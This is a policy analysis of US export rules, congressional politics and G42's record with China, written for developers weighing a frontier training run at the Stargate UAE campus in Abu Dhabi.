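| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
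|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably | No | – |
| Anthropic and all other companies | No, unless BIS adds them | No, unless BIS adds them | – |

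The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies, government contractors or recipients of government grants. Any of these would have to be listed separately, as G42 is.

The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient of the chips) and all end users are on the list, so a listed developer could still fail to qualify. BIS included all subsidiaries of the eight American companies. For G42, it named one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and listed Core42 separately. Khazna is not on the list. It may not need to be if it only supplies the building and power, but the shipping documents should not name it as the recipient of the chips until lawyers confirm that it qualifies.

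Developers that rent their computing face a related problem. Anthropic, for example, could ask Amazon or Google to install chips in Abu Dhabi and then train on them. Both cloud companies are on the list, but BIS did not explain in the rule whether a customer that trains on rented chips counts as an end user. Applying for a place on the list first would be safer. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser during the 30-day review, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant.

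BIS did not limit the number of chips a listed company may receive, so the regulation includes neither the reported quota of 500,000 a year nor the reported split of four-fifths to American companies and one-fifth to G42. BIS also did not require the chips to be installed at the campus. G42 could install them elsewhere in the UAE, which would suit the dispersed network of sites it was reportedly considering after Iran's attacks.

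BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips.

The rule took effect immediately and without public consultation because US law exempts export controls from the usual procedure. BIS could tighten the rule or remove a company in the same way, even though an American developer's approval has no expiry date.

### The April 2027 deadline for G42

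The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS acts first. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives 10 April, which is 270 days after the rule's publication on 14 July. A developer should plan for the earlier date.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies would have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The binding text is stricter, since it ends the authorisation automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention a change of nationality. Even if G42 became a U.S. company in time, it would apparently still need BIS to publish a notice.

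BIS did not define what counts as a US company. It described the eight American firms on the list as "U.S.-headquartered" but used different words for what G42 has to become. G42 might qualify by registering in the United States, moving its headquarters there or selling most of its shares to Americans. These options would affect security very differently. A new American holding company could leave Sheikh Tahnoun in charge of the same staff and buildings, whereas a majority owner such as a US cloud company could replace the management and would answer to American courts.

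According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised the more demanding version, in which US investors would own most of G42. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that G42 was in exploratory talks about options that included an American majority shareholder and a new vehicle in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. If the talks have not advanced since, the company has about four months left to complete a sale that both governments would want to examine closely.

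Most of the computing power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE would arrive after that date. OpenAI and Oracle could keep importing chips for their own use. Shipments to G42 would need a new approval or a licence, and shipments to an American company might too if G42 also counted as an end user. G42 could probably keep running the chips it had already installed, because the licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within the country, not the use of installed chips. A developer that relied on G42's chips could therefore keep its existing cluster but might be unable to expand it.

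### Did the security conditions lapse with the licences?

Critics of the July rule argue that Washington gave up its control over how the UAE uses the chips. According to a detailed analysis in Just Security, state-backed companies such as G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. The limits on remote access from China were part of the export licences, so they ended when G42 no longer needed a licence. US officials would also find it harder to protect model weights from theft, because they have less information and less legal authority. The analysis finds that the UAE made no new security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on China or Russia. It also notes the Trump family's business links with G42's chairman.

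Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary as inaccurate. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that the company said raising the UAE's export status would improve security.

Lawyers who advise exporters describe the change as more limited. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasises that only three categories of approved entities can receive the chips without a licence, and Skadden sets out the same categories. Ordinary Emirati companies therefore gained no new access to advanced chips. BIS also stated that a place on the list does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which requires licences for dangerous end uses, such as weapons programmes, and for blacklisted buyers. However, some of that part's restrictions on goods for missile systems no longer apply to the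 UAE.

The lawyers are right that the list controls who receives the chips, but the critics are right that it lacks the conditions a licence can set on how the recipient guards them and whom it serves. For companies on the list, the July rule does not require audits, reports to BIS about customers or any standard of building security. It also does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture. The export regulations generally release a buyer from a licence's conditions once the same goods no longer need a licence, so G42's November 2025 conditions have probably lapsed, even for chips it already received under them.

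G42 may well still be following its security procedures, but the consequence of dropping them has changed. Under the licence, breaching the conditions would have violated US export law. Now the main sanction is that BIS could let the approval expire in April or remove the company from the list. That gives G42 a strong incentive to keep the procedures while it waits for a decision. The incentive would weaken if BIS granted a permanent exemption, unless American ownership brought closer supervision.

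BIS's November 2026 rule has since dealt with part of the remote-access problem. No similar rule has replaced the conditions on physical and network security. Losing those conditions may matter less to a developer such as OpenAI than to Washington, because the developer has its own reasons to protect its weights and can write its requirements into the contract. But the developer can no longer assume that BIS has checked the Emirati side of the arrangement.

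### What binds a training run on the campus

These terms apply to a developer that wants to train a frontier model there:

- The recipient of the advanced chips and all their end users must be on the approved-entity list, or the exporter needs a licence.
- The part 744 controls on end uses and end users apply even to companies on the list.
- Passing the chips to an unlisted company in the UAE requires a licence, and sending them on to another country may require one.
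- From 6 April 2027, new chips for G42 or Core42 depend on a further decision by BIS.
- The reservation of the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers is a political commitment, and the two governments have not published a procedure for enforcing it.

The published terms leave out several things that a developer might expect to find:

- They do not require government permission for a training run, and they do not limit its size.
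- They do not cap the share of a company's computing power that can stand in the UAE.
- They do not set a standard for protecting weights, vetting staff or limiting network connections. The Regulated Technology Environment may cover some of this for chips that G42 owns.
- They do not oblige anyone to join the common operating picture, which is voluntary.
- They do not prevent the UAE government from inspecting the site, demanding data or taking control of the machines.

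## Whether US permission would last: the dispute in Congress

An American developer can build in Abu Dhabi today because the executive branch has allowed it. Congress has not approved the campus by law, and BIS can shorten the approved-entity list as quickly as it wrote it. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, a year before the next US president takes office. Many of the site's chips would therefore be used mostly under an administration that had no part in the deal.

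Permission can also change within a single administration. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic models and fully withdrew them by the end of the month, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company had sued. The department said it might revisit the question.

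### Leakage to China and computing power moving offshore

Members of both parties worry that China will obtain chips located in the Gulf or gain access to them. Members of Congress have repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China, according to Just Security. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote in November 2026 that he had warned the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access (Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*).

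The UAE responds that its audited procedures keep controlled technology away from unauthorised users. The quality of the UAE's export controls is the only reason the US government gave for the July 2026 rule that is relevant to where the chips might go. The defence partnership and the war with Iran are reasons to reward an ally.

Critics also object that American AI capacity will move offshore, a concern that would apply even if no chip ever reached China. The Senate Banking Committee's minority staff have made a version of this objection. Just Security argues that the July rule gave away control over computing power, possibly one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years, and increased Emirati influence over US AI policy. The administration responds by pointing to promised matching Emirati investment in American data centres. That investment would add capacity at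 home, but it would not reduce the leverage that a large cluster in Abu Dhabi would give the UAE.

Legislators have mostly acted on this second worry through bills about chip supply and where a company locates its own computing power. These bills apply to all foreign countries, not just those in the Gulf.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July 2026 rule corrupt on the day BIS released it. Her charge concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026), Warren said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in the company. Citing Trump's latest financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million in connection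 with the deal. MGX had also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance.

Just Security values the national security adviser's stake at half a billion dollars and notes that he bought it before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish that the purchase led to the approval. The same approval covered Saudi Arabia's Humain, and the department held back licences for months while it pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges, which would be surprising if the purchase had secured the approval. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the financial dealings had influenced it.

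Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to explain the rule to Congress. She and other Senate Democrats also called for hearings on whether Emirati investments in World Liberty had affected decisions on chips and arms sales.

The allegation matters to a developer even if nobody proves it. A later administration would find it easier to cancel a permission that many legislators regard as bought than one that Congress had debated and approved. Just Security similarly judges that the decision may be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes. The inquiry could also draw in the developer, since MGX is an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

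Warren objected specifically to licence-free chips for G42 and favourable treatment for MGX, and cited reported concerns that sensitive technology was reaching China. The passages that CNBC quotes do not criticise the exemptions for Microsoft, OpenAI and the other American companies on the list.

### The chip bills in the annual defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so legislators attach measures to it that might fail alone. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his GAIN AI Act into the Senate's version. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the final text.

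Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Senate added to its defence bill in July. Tech companies opposed it and two related bills, and Semafor reported in August that the White House did too. The politics shifted in November, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson then spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports.

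Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). He was the last legislator whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package holds three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for less advanced ones.
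- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and has no direct bearing on where a data centre stands.

The three do not include the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Negotiators instead put remote access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick into the AI OVERWATCH Act.

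President Trump may have little choice about signing the bill. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the defence money, including money for the Iran war, too much to veto it. In the same story, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, guessed that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was up to 65%. He expected Trump to extract concessions in return.

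If the package passes, the Chip Security Act would affect a developer in Abu Dhabi the most. The Commerce Department would have to track the developer's chips, though perhaps not immediately. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with an assessment of which methods could reliably verify what has happened to a chip. The UAE is not a country of concern under the AI OVERWATCH Act. As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of the three bills would reverse the July rule.

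### Keeping most of a company's computing power at home

The text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains a provision that bears more directly on foreign training sites than the ban on sales to China. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, BIS would designate certain American companies as "trusted United States persons". A trusted company could send advanced chips to almost any country outside Group D:5, Hong Kong and Macau without the usual licences, provided that it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. Within 90 days of the law's enactment BIS would have to ask the public what standards such a company should meet and then write the rules. The bill sets some of them in advance:

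- The company may not place a majority of its total processing performance outside the United States.
- Entities based in countries of concern may own no more than 10% of it.
- It must meet security standards for buildings, networks, remote access and the repair and disposal of chips.
- It must check who its customers are, and undergo an annual audit or attest that it complies.

The House version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), has the same majority condition. So does the earlier *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, sponsored. Under this condition, a company that wanted to keep one gigawatt in the UAE, and had no other foreign sites, would need at least one gigawatt of similar chips in the United States. Under the diffusion rule, it would have needed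 13.3 gigawatts outside the UAE, including at least 7.1 in the United States.

| Text | Minimum share in the United States | Limit for a single foreign country | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (repealed) | 50% | 7%, outside the 18 allies | Universal validated status |
| GAIN AI Act, House text, October 2025 | Half | None | No licence for its own chips in most countries |
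| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in both chambers | Half | None | No licence for its own chips in most countries |
| BIS rule on the UAE, July 2026 (in force) | None | None | No licence in the UAE, if it is on the list |

The condition applies only to companies that use the exemption. OpenAI can already send chips to Abu Dhabi without it because it is on the BIS list. Anthropic is not on the list and would gain more from the exemption, as would any American company that wanted to build in Saudi Arabia. MGX's investment would not cause OpenAI or Anthropic to breach the ownership limit, since the UAE is not a country of concern.

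Companies already on BIS's UAE list might still want the designation as insurance, because an exemption written into law would survive if BIS scrapped the list. However, BIS would still decide who counts as trusted and could use other parts of its regulations. The exemption depends on who owns and controls the chips, so a developer that rented from Oracle would have to rely on Oracle's designation. It is unclear from the texts whether rented chips would count towards the developer's own share at home.

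These terms would disadvantage G42. Selling a majority to American investors might make it a US company, but it would still have to hold at least as much computing power in the United States as it held abroad. The Senate text tells BIS to consider extending the exemption to allied countries, but the UAE would not qualify because the text defines allies as the members of Country Group A on 1 January 2026, six months before the UAE joined. The sponsors wrote that date before the UAE joined, so they probably did not mean it as a snub.

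It is uncertain whether the exemption survives in the defence bill. The July summary from Banks's office, reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists four main provisions and mentions neither the exemption nor the majority condition. Anyone assessing a foreign site would need to check the final text for both.

Warren and Cotton both sponsored the Senate bill in April, along with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. The sponsors include some of the sharpest critics of chip exports, yet the bill would let a trusted American company keep up to half of its computing power abroad, with no limit for any one country. These critics mostly object to foreign ownership of the chips and to access by China.

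### No bill forbids training abroad

None of these bills prohibits American companies from training models abroad or limits the size of a foreign training run. The majority condition depends only on where the chips are installed, so a company with 60% of its computing power in the United States could use all of that for serving models and train its largest model in Abu Dhabi. The one US rule that singled out training ended with the diffusion rule in November.

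One sentence in the Senate's GAIN AI text comes closest to a general ban. In the version printed in September 2025, US policy should be "to deny licenses for the export of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips", including any with a processing performance of 4,800 or more (U.S. Congress, 2025). An H100 scores about 15,800. The sentence names no destination, so read literally it would cover licences for Britain as well as China. However, it was a statement of policy, and the next section dealt with giving American buyers priority over countries of concern.

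Opponents saw the GAIN AI Act as a return to the diffusion rule. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the act would "resurrect key features" of that rule. The criticism is fair about the share of computing power a company must keep at home, but the House text had neither the country caps nor the 7% limit that would have kept a gigawatt cluster out of the Gulf. Its rule giving priority to American buyers would not have affected the UAE either. It required sellers to give Americans at least 15 days' public notice before selling to a buyer from a country of concern, and G42 is not such a buyer.

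### What changes in January 2027

After the November elections, Warren is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export-control bills. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the committee, was already calling her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" in late November. According to Talking Points Memo, he told Politico that she and a number of the committee's Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if pressure from Trump made his own party less interested. Cramer was talking about Nvidia, but Warren has already called the UAE rule corrupt, so it is an obvious next subject for her as chairman.

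In the House, export-control bills go to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, as a cosponsor, so a change of party control would not put an opponent of the bill in charge of the committee.

As chairman, Warren could schedule the hearings she asked for in July and seek documents about how BIS chose the companies on its list. A law to reverse the UAE rule would be much harder to pass, because Trump could veto it and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Talking Points Memo reported that a bill with tighter controls on chip exports might attract that many votes, but that coalition formed around China, and some of its Republicans may not want to punish a country that has supported the United States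 in a war. Opponents of the deal would do better to attach a condition to next year's defence bill, or to press the Commerce Department while it decides whether to extend G42's approval beyond April.

The Commerce Department's leadership may also change. Reuters reported in November that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push out Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who decides which companies join the approved-entity list. A developer waiting for a place on the list could therefore have to deal with a new secretary.

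Countries that want the same terms may also apply pressure. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for them, and doubts that the United States can keep favouring the UAE alone. If BIS grants these requests, the UAE's status would be less unusual and so harder to single out, but critics would have a much larger export policy to attack.

For chips that an American company owns, permission looks fairly safe until January 2029, because the president supports the deal and the strictest bills in Congress leave room for such sites. Permission is less secure for chips that G42 owns, because Warren has directed her criticism at them and their exemption expires first. After January 2029, permission is not secure for either group of chips, and a developer cannot use a contract to protect itself from a future administration.

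The likely damage is that new deliveries would stop while the installed chips kept running. A site that serves customers could operate that way for some years, but a site meant for frontier training would soon be too small, because the record for the largest cluster has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, a cluster that held the record when deliveries stopped in early 2029 would be about a third of the record size a year later.

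## Checking the local operator: G42's record with China

G42's history with China is one of the main reasons critics in Congress want closer scrutiny of the company, whose approval to receive American chips expires in April 2027. A developer has a more practical reason to study that history, because G42 would build the site and its employees might work beside the machines. Most of the public record concerns investments, contracts and staff with Chinese connections. The most serious allegation, that technology from G42 reached the Chinese military, comes from anonymous sources.

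### Founding and early business in China

Sheikh Tahnoon founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a business news site that examined the company's corporate records in November 2023. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and was chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter. DarkMatter had recruited former staff of US intelligence agencies, and the system they built there later served for spying on the Emirati government's opponents. DarkMatter closed after a public scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study of G42 and its partnership with Microsoft.

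Xiao's dealings with China began before G42 existed. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. G42 later opened two Chinese subsidiaries, and its chief investment officer, Zhang Xiaoping, ran both. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to surveil China's Uyghurs.

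G42 worked more closely with Chinese medical companies during the pandemic. In 2020 it ran a Covid vaccine trial with the state-owned drug maker Sinopharm, and the two formed a joint venture to manufacture the vaccine for the Middle East. G42 also announced a Covid testing laboratory with the genomics company BGI. In March 2023 BIS put several BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive American goods, because it feared their genetic data would help the Chinese government with surveillance. That year G42 set up a $10 billion investment fund, 42X, which bought a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

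G42 answered The Wire China in general terms, saying that it worked with leading companies "with shared values". The evidence for these ties is strong because it comes largely from company filings and press releases. It shows that G42 did business with companies that the US government had sanctioned or would soon sanction, but not that G42 gave them American technology.

### American pressure in 2023

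US officials began pressing G42 to choose between the United States and China in the spring of 2023. The fullest account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, which Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* summarises. Alan Estevez, who then ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the UAE could not work with both countries on sensitive technology. In June American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed to them. Some officials had discussed putting G42 on the Entity List instead.

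Estevez later concluded that G42 was keeping its word, but others in the administration doubted it. The White House asked the CIA for its own assessment, and the agency sent Jonny Gannon, a senior officer, to Abu Dhabi. He collected intelligence on G42 and told the Emiratis what they had to change. When he learned something that contradicted Xiao's promises, he quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

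The evidence suggests that Xiao's promises were unreliable unless someone checked them, and that G42 responded when someone did. But telling a company what an intelligence agency has found also shows it what the agency can see. G42 could have ended the activity or hidden it better, and Gannon's sources might not have been able to tell which.

The dispute became public on 27 November 2023, when The New York Times reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao. US officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder's summary of the article. Fortune (2023) noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed officials. Asked about the article two days later at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Xiao said he had not finished reading it.

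In December Xiao announced that G42 would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and buy American equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

### The House committee's letter and the Chinese shareholdings

The announcement did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). In a letter of 3 January 2024, he alleged that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies. He asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates and, if it refused, to explain why by 2 February.

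Gallagher cited press reports, corporate records and documents his committee had reviewed but did not publish with the letter. His case rested mainly on affiliations. Xiao had held posts in companies with Chinese subsidiaries, G42 worked with Huawei and BGI, and one of its research institutes had run joint projects with a Chinese scientist who later founded a state-backed AI laboratory in Beijing. He argued from these links that American hardware and software at G42 were at "significant risk" of diversion. He did not describe a shipment or file that G42 had diverted.

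On 11 January G42 denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex". It said a worldwide network of partnerships was standard practice for a technology company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). In February the 42X fund told the Financial Times that it had sold all its investments in China, and Gallagher welcomed the sale. A G42 representative later told CSIS researchers the company had given up its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023.

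In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had passed from G42 to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also oversees. CSIS judged that this looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment.

### Microsoft's investment and its assurances

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 on 15 April 2024, in a deal that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had partly brokered, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024). Microsoft took a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a positive development because it had pushed out Huawei.

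Despite its name, the accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which wrote it in close consultation with both governments (Microsoft, 2024). Each company gives assurances to its own government. When the companies signed it, the United States and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology.

Microsoft executives described some of the terms in a Reuters report, Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024):

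- G42 must establish who is using Microsoft's technology.
- It may not let Chinese companies use that technology to train AI models.
- Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, without going through Emirati courts.
- If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seize its assets in many countries.

Semafor reported further conditions, which CSIS summarised. G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department test the Microsoft-operated data centres for weaknesses that China could exploit.

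Another developer could adopt the London arbitration clause, which gives G42 a financial reason to comply. But arbitration happens after a breach, and no award can recover model weights that someone has copied. When it signed the deal, Microsoft had not settled how to protect weights. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that this was one of many details still to be worked out, and that the company was considering separate, locked areas within data centres.

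Members of Congress objected that they could not judge the safeguards because they had not seen them. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing. In a letter of 10 July 2024, published by the committee, he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the China committee, asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese military.

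### The report that G42 technology reached Chinese missiles

The most serious allegation became public in October 2025. The Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology the Chinese military then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17, which Chinese fighters could use against American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

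It was unclear whether G42 knew that the military would get the technology, and the transfer may not have broken any law. The underlying intelligence remains secret. If it is accurate, G42's January 2024 denial was wrong at least about where its technology had ended up.

Later accounts make the transfer sound more like chip smuggling. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote of "components", while American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* refers to advanced American semiconductors. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* calls it US technology. Middle East Eye's summary mentions software and does not identify it as American. The difference between chips and software matters to a developer because guards and inventories can keep track of chips, but software, like model weights, can leave over a network.

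The alleged transfer came before G42 promised to break with China, so it is not evidence that G42 broke that promise. American officials also had the intelligence before they negotiated with Sheikh Tahnoon in 2023, and they still chose to make a deal rather than blacklist the company.

Public reporting in 2026 has mostly added detail about those earlier years. The Senate Democrats, who were looking for evidence against G42, cite the missile report and the move of the shares to Lunate but no transfer of technology after 2022. They also report that Xiao and G42's general counsel joined the board of World Liberty Financial, but that has no bearing on whether G42's employees would leak anything.

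### What visitors saw at a G42 data centre

In October 2024 a group of American researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Four of them wrote the CSIS study: two from CSIS, one from the research organisation RAND and one from the Carnegie Endowment. The UAE government paid for the travel and accommodation of some of the group, though not RAND's members, and had no say in the study's text.

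G42 told the visiting researchers that it followed the export-licence conditions and had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST. It also said it ran extra checks on customers that trained frontier models. The researchers found these claims plausible and consistent with normal commercial practice, but could not fully verify them. They also doubted that commercial data-centre security was good enough anywhere, since it is mainly meant to stop criminals, not a determined state.

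A tour like this can confirm that a building has guards, locked doors and no obvious Huawei equipment, but visitors cannot see how engineers have configured the network, who holds the administrators' passwords or what is in other buildings. Khazna reportedly had 24 data centres in the UAE totalling 360 megawatts, so this site was equivalent to about 6% of its capacity. It was also a building for Microsoft, where G42 had the strongest reason to meet American expectations.

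Microsoft gave more direct evidence on the Chinese hardware: its officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment from G42's facilities and discard it. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it wanted its investment to go ahead, but it would also have suffered if Huawei equipment had stayed in buildings it relied on.

Accounts of how much Chinese hardware G42 removed differ by more than tenfold. A G42 representative told the researchers that it had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth, while the Wall Street Journal put the Huawei equipment at $150 million. The larger figure also covers other Chinese suppliers and may reflect the original purchase price, since another representative admitted that much of the equipment had already lost value. The gap is still a good reason to ask G42 for an itemised inventory.

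### Does a past tie predict a future leak?

G42's history shows that it had the contacts to pass technology to China. That history is weaker evidence of what the company would do now, because its incentives have changed. In 2022 G42 could work with both China and the United States, and it did not have an American chip supply on today's scale. If a leak were discovered today, G42 could lose that supply, Microsoft's partnership and its role in Stargate UAE.

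This argument depends on American technology staying more valuable to the UAE than Chinese technology. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS researchers that America's lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. One official said the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere. If China caught up in chips, or a future US administration stopped deliveries, G42 would have less to lose from a leak of the developer's weights, which would still be in Abu Dhabi.

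The UAE as a whole has not broken with China. Their non-oil trade was worth $82 billion in 2023, and their air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. A senior Emirati strategist told CSIS researchers that complete decoupling was "anathema" to the UAE's policymakers. CSIS found it odd that Beijing had not complained publicly when G42 discarded Chinese equipment, and suggested that the two governments might have reached a quiet understanding. Beijing's silence is weak evidence of one, since China had plenty of other business in the UAE to protect.

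A developer should therefore treat the record as a warning about what G42 might do if relations with Washington worsened, not as proof that it is leaking technology now. Even so, several years of good behaviour offer limited reassurance, because a theft of weights needs to succeed only once.

### What divestment and American ownership change

G42's shareholdings were probably the least dangerous of its Chinese ties, though they attracted much of the criticism. A small investor in ByteDance has no need to give ByteDance its technology, and selling the shares does not prevent anyone from copying files. The stakes mattered as a sign of common interests, and moving them to Lunate left those interests with Sheikh Tahnoon.

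Removing Huawei equipment did more, because whoever makes and maintains network equipment may be able to use it to get into the systems behind it. That route is closed only if G42 replaced all the Huawei equipment, including any in the networks that serve its buildings. The Emirati telecoms company e& is a possible weak point because it bought 40% of Khazna in 2021, according to CSIS, and agreed in February 2024 to keep working with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, including in data centres. A developer should find out whether e& still owns any of Khazna and whose equipment carries the site's traffic.

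American ownership, which BIS wants G42 to accept by April 2027, would help only if the new owners replaced the people with access to the machines or supervised them closely. Smith can question the management from Microsoft's board seat, but a director does not normally see who entered a server hall or copied a file.

### How a developer could check compliance

The US government is poorly placed to check G42. American Security Project notes that BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, after years of complaints that it was underfunded. The licence conditions that let it demand reports from G42 have probably lapsed. The Senate Democrats also object that G42 is helping to design the system for monitoring its own use of American chips, and could shape the standards to suit itself. Outside testers could reduce that problem if G42 did not choose them or control what they saw.

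Promises about hardware are much easier to verify than it is to prove that nobody has passed on software or know-how. An inspector can count chips and compare their serial numbers with delivery records, and can also check for Chinese network equipment if allowed to visit every building without notice. American officials learned of the alleged missile transfer through intelligence, and an audit of G42's data centres might well have missed it.

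Encryption could make checks even harder. Core42 and Microsoft offer Emirati customers a cloud service that keeps foreign governments from reading their data, even if a law such as the US CLOUD Act compels the provider to hand it over. On this service, an American inspector could probably see who the customer was and how many chips it used, but not what it was computing.

G42 also has a commercial reason to relax its controls. One executive told the CSIS researchers that compliance made its costs "too high" and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. This suggests that the controls had a practical effect, but also that G42 might loosen them if they were no longer required.

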